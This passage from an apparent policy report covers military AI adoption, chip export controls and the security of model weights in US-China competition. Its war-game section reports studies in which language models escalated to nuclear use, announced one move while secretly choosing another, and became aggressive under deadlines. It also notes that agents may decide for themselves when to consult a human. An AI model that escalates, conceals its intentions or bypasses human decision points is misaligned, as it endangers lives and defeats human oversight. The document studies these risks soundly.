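The Pentagon has since begun reorganising. In July 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

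*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable that the project's leaders issued on 30 November. They want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command begin operating by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but they wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act. They also set a 4 December deadline for directing the services to create career fields in robotics. The career fields may matter most, because officers have little reason to develop skills that won't get them promoted.

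Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army. Vincent points out that France eventually won the Hundred Years' War. The longbow suits Horowitz's argument better than Hegseth's, since it was cheap to make but took years of practice to use well.

China's leaders have made "intelligentised" warfare, in which armed forces use AI throughout planning, command and combat, an official aim. They treat it as the third stage of military development, after mechanising forces and connecting units through information networks. A 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised warfare as on the horizon, and in 2020 the Communist Party called for faster work on all three stages at once. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI and large amounts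 of data help commanders find and strike weak points in the systems that hold an enemy's forces together.

Jiutian, a large unmanned aircraft from the state-owned manufacturer AVIC, is one of the most visible Chinese projects. It weighs about 16 tonnes, can carry about six tonnes, and is meant to release swarms of smaller drones. Chinese media expected it to fly by the end of June 2025, but it first flew that December, in a test of the aircraft without the swarm. The programme's cost isn't public, but CSET estimated from 2020 procurement records that China was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on military AI as a whole.

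China may find it easier to turn commercial technology into military equipment, as Kahl and Mitre argue, but it is less clear that Chinese units will use the equipment well. In 2024, another CSET study found that experts writing in Chinese defence journals were worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and too little testing. The Chinese military hasn't fought a war since 1979, and Xi Jinping has removed many senior commanders since 2023. The removals could break resistance to new methods, or make officers afraid to try them.

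### How operational accidents happen

The Patriot air-defence system caused two fatal accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and neither involved anything like AGI. Patriot tracks objects, classifies them and either recommends firing or fires by itself.

On 23 March an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. Two safeguards should have prevented the launch, but the Tornado's identification signal probably wasn't working, and the battery lacked one set of codes for checking such signals. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so its crew couldn't compare their screen with the wider picture. They believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

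On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the operators saw what looked like an incoming missile and received an order to bring their launchers to readiness. They had left the system in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had meant to order a launch.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This way of operating suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced only nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

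The Tornado case shows the risk of relying on human approval alone. A person made the decision, but had little time and no independent information.

### Language models in crisis games

Language models bring a different danger if leaders or their staffs use them for advice in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight invented countries over 14 turns. Each country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

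All five models in the study escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated later. In a scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up 0.2 per cent of its actions, compared with 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 without safety training and none for the ordinary GPT-4. These models are long out of date, and the researchers presented the work as a proof of concept.

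In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

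At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Threats of all-out nuclear attack occurred in 76 per cent. After a nuclear move, the opponent reduced its aggression only a quarter of the time. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none did. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme.

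GPT-5.2's results also show that a reassuring test can mislead. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so he can't isolate their effect. He also designed the game to have winners, gave some leaders a taste for risk and told some players that their opportunity might not return. Having people play the same games would have shown how much of the aggression came from these instructions.

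*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, found far less nuclear use. The study, a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. It varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in under 2 per cent.

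The two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, so a model that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of decisions, independently each time, would use them in about 47 per cent of games. The rest of the gap is probably because the models in Payne's games had opponents and could lose.

Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression in an AI military adviser. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the difference between countries may reflect real differences in doctrine. They had no human answers for comparison,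 and a single multiple-choice question does not represent a crisis well.

Other experiments confirm how much the set-up matters. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) covers 320 games between models. War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic games, in 42.5 per cent of those where the models could communicate, and in every game where they knew play would end after ten rounds.

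### Whether adoption exchanges one danger for another

Critics can fairly object that adopting military AI instead of racing to AGI adds escalation risk while only partly reducing misalignment risk. Supporters reply that testing, human decision points and narrow uses can keep the danger small.

The best evidence for testing and careful set-up comes from *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, in which Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict off-the-shelf models in national security are premature.

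That conclusion goes too far, because the study behind it used only the scenario without an initial conflict and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. GPT-5.2 also looked restrained until it faced a deadline, which is when leaders would most need reliable advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method can yet verify that an advanced model won't make decisions leading to catastrophic escalation. Tests can rule out a bad system, but a model that passes them may still be unsafe in a crisis unlike any it has seen.

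Requiring a human decision helps only if the person has time, separate information and permission to refuse. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) raises a further problem with agents built on language models. Programmers fixed when older systems had to ask a person, but an agent may decide this for itself or interpret a written rule about asking in an unexpected way. Armed forces could avoid this by using a stop mechanism outside the model, such as a separate switch that the agent can't operate.

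Narrow use is the most convincing of the three replies because it doesn't depend on predicting a model's behaviour. The table gives a rough judgement of five uses.

| Use | Harm from a likely mistake | Chance to catch it | Need for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | A grounded vehicle or a wasted part | Good | Low |
| Searching images for targets | An attack on the wrong people | Good if analysts have time | Low to moderate |
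| Guiding a drone to a chosen target | A missed or wrong target | Very small after launch | Low |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | A broken network | Good if staff test repairs first | High |
| Advising leaders in a nuclear crisis | War | Poor under time pressure | High |

A force can adopt the first four uses, refuse the last, and still get most of the gains that exist today. The crisis games are a reason to refuse only the last use, and they don't weaken the case for using AI to improve maintenance.

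Some escalation risk would remain even then. Rendall and colleagues warn that faster military AI gives leaders less time in a crisis, and that a state losing ground might be tempted to automate its nuclear response, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. An enemy might also trick the AI that analysts rely on. If both sides can find targets in minutes, each has more reason to strike first, however carefully people check the targets. On the four questions for judging any strategy, military adoption therefore does well on frontier speed but badly on dangerous uses and the risk of war.

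### How far armed forces depend on frontier developers

In early 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta still prohibited military uses of their models, according to Rivera and colleagues. That soon changed, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the contracts add little money to the race. They may affect it more by persuading officials that national security depends on these companies.

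In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed how much influence developers should have over military use of their models. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to let its models support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might serve a foreign enemy. Anthropic responded by going to court. Also around late February, OpenAI agreed terms for the use of its models on classified networks.

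Both sides had a reasonable concern. A defence ministry can't let a supplier decide during an operation what its software may do. But a developer may know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable, and that knowledge could save lives when the model is used in fully autonomous weapons. The government allowed six months to phase out Anthropic's products in defence, which suggests that replacing a supplier is troublesome but possible. DoorDash also estimated that replacing an embedded Chinese model would take six months.

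The dependence is greatest in cyber defence and general analysis. Smaller firms can supply drone guidance and maintenance software, and a force can run open-weight models on its own computers. Chinese researchers already do this. In 2025, a team at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system built on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. The comparison measured speed, not the quality of the plans. An American force whose systems let it switch models would lose less in the next dispute with a supplier and have less reason to fund a race to AGI.

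### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

International rules won't settle these questions soon. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The talks took place under a weapons convention whose 128 member states can each block a decision. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker result.

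The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither step sets a standard for how much time or information those humans must have.

The Autonomous Warfare Command should be operating before the UN text is due, so its training manuals, buying rules and firing procedures will come first. American diplomats will probably defend whatever the command has already adopted. Congress could influence those rules sooner, because Hegseth needs its approval for a permanent command. Congress could make approval conditional on independent testing, public reporting of serious accidents and a ban on AI advice about nuclear use.

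## Slowing the rival with export controls on chips

Putting AI to better use strengthens a country directly, while export controls on chips slow its rival. These controls are the main American tool for keeping a lead without moving faster, but many people who want the United States to move faster also support them.

### Why governments control chips

Ideas and data are easy to copy, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A government with influence over these three firms can affect most of the world's supply.

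Frontier training also needs huge numbers of chips. When Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024, it installed about 100,000 of them. A smuggler might hide a few hundred chips, but a cluster of that size fills large buildings and uses as much electricity as a small city.

Officials can count chips and rate their performance. Under American rules, a chip's score for total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

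In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces this approach to researchers who worried that anyone might misuse advanced AI. The focus moved to China in 2021 and 2022, a shift Triolo considers a mistake.

### The rules since 2022

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of chips with a score of at least 4,800 and fast links to other chips, along with advanced chipmaking tools |
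| October 2023 | Dropped the condition about fast links and lowered some limits |
| December 2024 | Added high-speed memory, more tools and many more Chinese companies |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, which it never enforced |
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, then reversed the decision that summer |
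| January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries |

The first rule covered only chips that exceeded its limits on both computing performance and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling to China. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these modified chips to train V3, the model it built R1 on. The 2023 rule covered the modified chips too, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with it.

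The January 2026 rule went in the opposite direction. It put into effect Trump's December decision to allow H200 sales, for which the government would receive a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. That ceiling is more than four times the 2022 threshold, though still too low for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The exporter has to show that:

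- American customers won't wait longer for their own orders;
- shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half of its shipments to American users;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment, if only by sampling.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said in its announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). He also pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

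Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips were still negligible in July. Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence allowed up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

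AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the shipments had stopped and gave no reason.

The administration had tightened the rules again the day before, with Trump due to meet Xi in Shenzhen three days later. Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, but they could rent time on chips that somebody else owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to supply any data centre that will provide Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing power.

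That means a combined score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach it, less than 1 per cent of the number of chips xAI installed in Memphis. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between them. Providers already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

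The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company will receive them. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule.

Officials will judge applications for remote access case by case, so the rule's effect depends on which officials decide. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). But the Commerce Department, which had been hurrying the H200 approvals, will administer it.

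### Effects on Chinese compute

American firms control about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese firms. Export controls can't explain the whole gap, because American companies also spend far more. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies have tried to make up for the shortage in four ways.

**Smuggling.** In 2025 the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The American government has been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies wanted to put it on a trade blacklist but the Commerce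 Department had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

**Renting chips abroad** has probably become at least as important. Washington announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it took 18 months to issue a replacement. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that in that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, expects the new rule to affect China much more than blacklisting one company would.

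Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese output has grown since, and James says Chinese-made chips are taking over the Chinese market. But a large market share may be weak evidence of China's ability to train AI models if the chips are slower or if Beijing keeps better foreign chips out. The controls on chipmaking tools matter most here, because Chinese factories have more trouble making fast chips in quantity without ASML's best machines.

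Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, but that analysts also credit more efficient methods for Chinese labs' progress. These methods help a company reach a given level of capability with the chips it has, but they don't close the gap in compute, since American companies can use the same methods on seven times as many chips.

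### The size of the lead

Estimates made since April 2026 disagree about both the lead and its direction.

American government testers found that DeepSeek V4, then China's best model, trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute then wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind, with a best guess of six, and added that a month now contains more progress than it used to.

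Estimates of the gap in percentages look smaller and have been falling. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. But percentage gaps can shrink because both countries' models are approaching the top score on a test. A month later Ahmed reported that the lag might grow to nine months.

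A reasonable working estimate is that Chinese AI models trail American ones by seven months. That is the average gap since 2023 on Epoch AI's index, where it has ranged from four to 14 months. The gap today is plausibly about four to nine months.

The controls have therefore affected the American lead less than China's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If chips were all that mattered, a country with one-seventh of the compute would need 2.8 halvings to catch up, or about 22 months. The actual lag is about a third of that. Chinese companies can concentrate their chips on a few training runs, and they learn a great deal from American models and research.

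Nobody can observe how large the American lead would be without export controls. The lead hasn't clearly grown since 2022, which counts against claims that the controls have had a large effect. But Chinese companies spent much of that time using modified, rented or smuggled chips, so the controls have never had a full test. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the case for a larger effect in May 2025, when he said DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but the claim is plausible. If Washington enforces the November rule, there should be better evidence in 2027.

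### Running faster or buying time

A government that has slowed its rival can use the lead to move further ahead, or give up some of the lead to do safety work.

In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner urged the United States to reach superintelligence first, but he also thought a lead of a year or two would be far safer than one of a month or two. With the longer lead, Americans could pause during an intelligence explosion to work on alignment and still finish first. This is the lead-burning that Carlsmith describes, and it depends on a racing government agreeing to stop when it is most tempted to continue.

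Amodei supports chip controls because they let democracies slow down without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

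Whether controls count as racing depends partly on how racing is defined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include slowing competitors among the aims of a country that races. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, makes a case for controls that fits that description. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Amodei treats the same controls as a way to avoid racing.

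Under the two philosophers' definition, a racing country also refuses to slow its own frontier development. A country that denies its rival chips therefore isn't racing if it also limits its own developers, but it might be if it lets them go as fast as they can. The two policies look alike from Beijing, because Chinese companies lose the same chips under either. The United States therefore has to show its restraint through something other than the controls, such as public limits on American companies.

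### How many generations the lead covers

In a second essay, in November 2026, Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If American developers waited that long with every generation, China kept its present pace, and nothing rebuilt the American lead, each wait would shorten that lead by 60 to 90 days.

| Lead | In days | Full waits of 60 days | Full waits of 90 days |
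|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Four months | 122 | 2 | 1 |
| Seven months | 213 | 3 | 2 |
| Nine months | 274 | 4 | 3 |

With a seven-month lead, the United States could hold back two or three generations before China caught up. If each new generation took four months to build, the policy could last about a year and a half at most. The United States would have to end it sooner to stay slightly ahead.

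Shorter waits cover more generations but don't add time for safety work, because the waits combined can't exceed the lead. The present lead of seven months is a little over half of the shortest period Amodei thinks would make a great difference, so it isn't enough for his plan by itself. Either something has to rebuild the lead as Americans use it up, or China has to slow down as well.

Export controls could offset some of the lead lost by waiting. Suppose the leading developers take 120 days to build each generation and then wait 75 days before starting the next, while Chinese developers without controls would take 120 days per generation. To keep the lead constant, controls would have to slow Chinese developers by 38 per cent, so that each generation took them 195 days. If controls slowed them by only 20 per cent, each generation would take them 150 days. The lead would then shrink by 45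 days per generation instead of 75, and a seven-month lead would last four generations instead of two.

Nothing since 2022 suggests that export controls have slowed China by 38 per cent relative to the United States. If they had, China's lag would have grown steadily. An American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Waiting too long would be worse in an intelligence explosion, because a rival 60 days behind could catch up much more in that time.

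### Objections to the controls

Triolo thinks the export controls have done more harm than good. He puts the damage to the chip industry's supply chain at hundreds of billions of dollars, which leaves companies such as Nvidia and ASML with less to spend on research. Defenders can argue that AI chips have been in short supply, so Nvidia could sell other customers many of the chips it couldn't sell to China. That argument is weaker for makers of chipmaking equipment such as ASML, because their Chinese customers are harder to replace.

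A second complaint is that controls push China to make its own chips. They have given Chinese chipmakers customers who would have preferred Nvidia. But China set targets for a domestic chip industry in 2015, seven years before the first of these rules. And when Washington offered better chips, the H200s, Beijing held most of them back, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sales keep China dependent. By then Beijing had three years of evidence that Washington could cut off the supply, so it might have responded differently to an offer in 2022.

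Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold their country back. After the November rule, the Foreign Ministry condemned "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Deccan Chronicle, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026) and threatened countermeasures (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China had leverage because a deadline for a minerals deal was close (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026). Washington can reply that the rule isn't meant to hold back the whole Chinese economy, since it exempts online shops and social media. But the rule covers any other Chinese company that rents enough compute, including one working on medicines.

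Such resentment could also make the leader less safe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a fully informed leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6, or a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If controls raise the lead to 0.5 but also raise enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent. A longer lead improves safety in this model only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

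Triolo's most serious worry is Taiwan. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI on chips from TSMC, he argues, it might act against the island when it otherwise wouldn't. Controls add to this danger by reducing what China would lose if TSMC's factories stopped. Beijing has many other reasons for wanting Taiwan and for avoiding a war, so chips alone are unlikely to decide whether it acts. The scenario also depends on Beijing believing that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, and it would have less reason to believe this if the United States combined controls with a visible slowdown rather than a sprint.

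Export controls don't rule out every agreement with China. Triolo wrote in 2025 that American policy would keep blocking an international system for AI safety, but days after the new rule, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans in charge of military AI decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. An agreement to limit frontier training would require much more of China than such a vague promise, and China might well demand chips in return.

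### The four risk questions

Controls slow frontier development in China, but they can speed it up in the United States. While chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell to a Chinese developer is available to an American one, and the January rule requires exporters to serve American customers first. Controls therefore reduce overall misalignment risk only if they lower it in China by more than they raise it in the United States. That is doubtful when American companies are the ones at the frontier, unless American developers are limited too.

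Export controls on chips have little effect on dangerous uses of AI. A shortage of compute may delay some Chinese military and surveillance systems, but Triolo doubts that military-linked organisations would ever have sent sensitive data to rented chips abroad. Many military systems also run on modest hardware.

Export controls on chips carry a higher risk of war than spreading AI through the economy does, because of Taiwan and because each new round of controls gives China a reason to retaliate. The risk is greatest if the controls nearly succeed, since a government that believes it is falling permanently behind has the most reason to act early.

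Washington can change a licensing rule in a day, and has done so often enough that neither Nvidia nor Beijing can plan around it, but the consequences are harder to undo. The roughly 80,000 chips that Nvidia sold this autumn will keep working for years even if the rule changes, so an official who is unsure about a sale loses less by refusing it for six months than by allowing it. Repeated refusals also have a lasting effect, because a Chinese chip factory that opens to fill the gap won't close when sales resume.

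## Protecting models and research from theft

Export controls limit what China can buy, but they don't stop anyone from copying American models and methods. A racing country needs good security because a lead does little good if the rival can steal it, and a country that slows down needs it even more. Suppose an American developer finishes a model seven months ahead of China and waits 75 days before using it to build the next one. If a Chinese developer with enough chips steals the model on the first day of the wait, it catches up at once and can spend the 75 days building the next model itself. The United States would then have lost its lead without the pause making anyone safer.

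A dangerous model can be stolen even if its developer never releases it, because the developer still has to store it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that companies should start by protecting the models they use only internally. Those are probably the most capable, and some have no safeguards because researchers need to test them without any.

### What a rival can take

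Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model immediately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Stolen training methods can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, though they don't provide a working model. Outputs are the easiest to get, since any customer can collect them and use them to train another model, which is called distillation.

| What leaks | Usual route | What the rival gains | Main defences |
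|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hacking, disloyal staff | A complete model at once | Few copies on guarded servers, staff vetting, government help against foreign spies |
| Methods | Code, documents, conversations, departing staff | Better models for years, if it has the chips and engineers | Dividing knowledge between teams, rules on publication and departures |
| Outputs | Customer accounts, sometimes under false names | Selected skills in a cheaper model | Identity checks, warnings shared between companies, penalties |

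Methods are the hardest of these to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 ways to steal them. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its methods are also in messages, on laptops and in people's heads, and a researcher could explain some of the most valuable ones in a short conversation. The experts consulted for the report worried most about spies who work through people, and about staff who talk too much.

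Better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. A rival whose methods were seven months out of date could therefore steal the current ones and get the effect of about 1.8 times as many chips. That wouldn't make up for America's sevenfold advantage in compute, but it would weaken the export controls, and the rival could repeat the theft.

### RAND's five security levels

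Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. Each level describes the attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
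| 4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

Even level 5 requires only that a developer could plausibly claim to stop such operations. For competition with China, the important step is from level 3 to level 4, the first level at which a developer could expect to stop most attacks by a major intelligence service.

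*Closing the AI Security Gap*, the most recent overall assessment, puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3. This is an outsider's estimate, because the companies don't publish their levels, according to a talk called *Security*. Even level 3 may be too high, since it is supposed to stop disloyal employees, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's monitoring in August still didn't cover all staff or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

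Anthropic also had several security lapses in the spring. A misconfigured website revealed the existence of its Mythos Preview model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. None of these lapses required the skills of a foreign intelligence service, though using a model isn't the same as having its weights.

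Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, sets the company the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic says it can't guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers. It aims to complete most of its long list of planned security improvements by July 2027. But it thinks AI could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so its models may become much more valuable to steal several months before the improvements are finished.

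Companies probably can't reach the top security levels alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 5 to require isolated buildings and staff with security clearances, which can take years to arrange. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to specify what a level 5 data centre would need.

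### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, and that the companies had spread their requests across many accounts and services to avoid detection. They thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but didn't direct it.

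The agencies also criticized the well-known figure of $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training a model. They said it left out the cost of data from illicit distillation, as Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. But DeepSeek had never presented the figure as the full cost, and its technical report said it excluded earlier research and experiments.

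China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies provided no evidence.

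The Chinese defence is partly right. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, and American developers face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission. But the technique's legitimacy doesn't excuse using false accounts or breaking the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, which restrict using their models to train competitors. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

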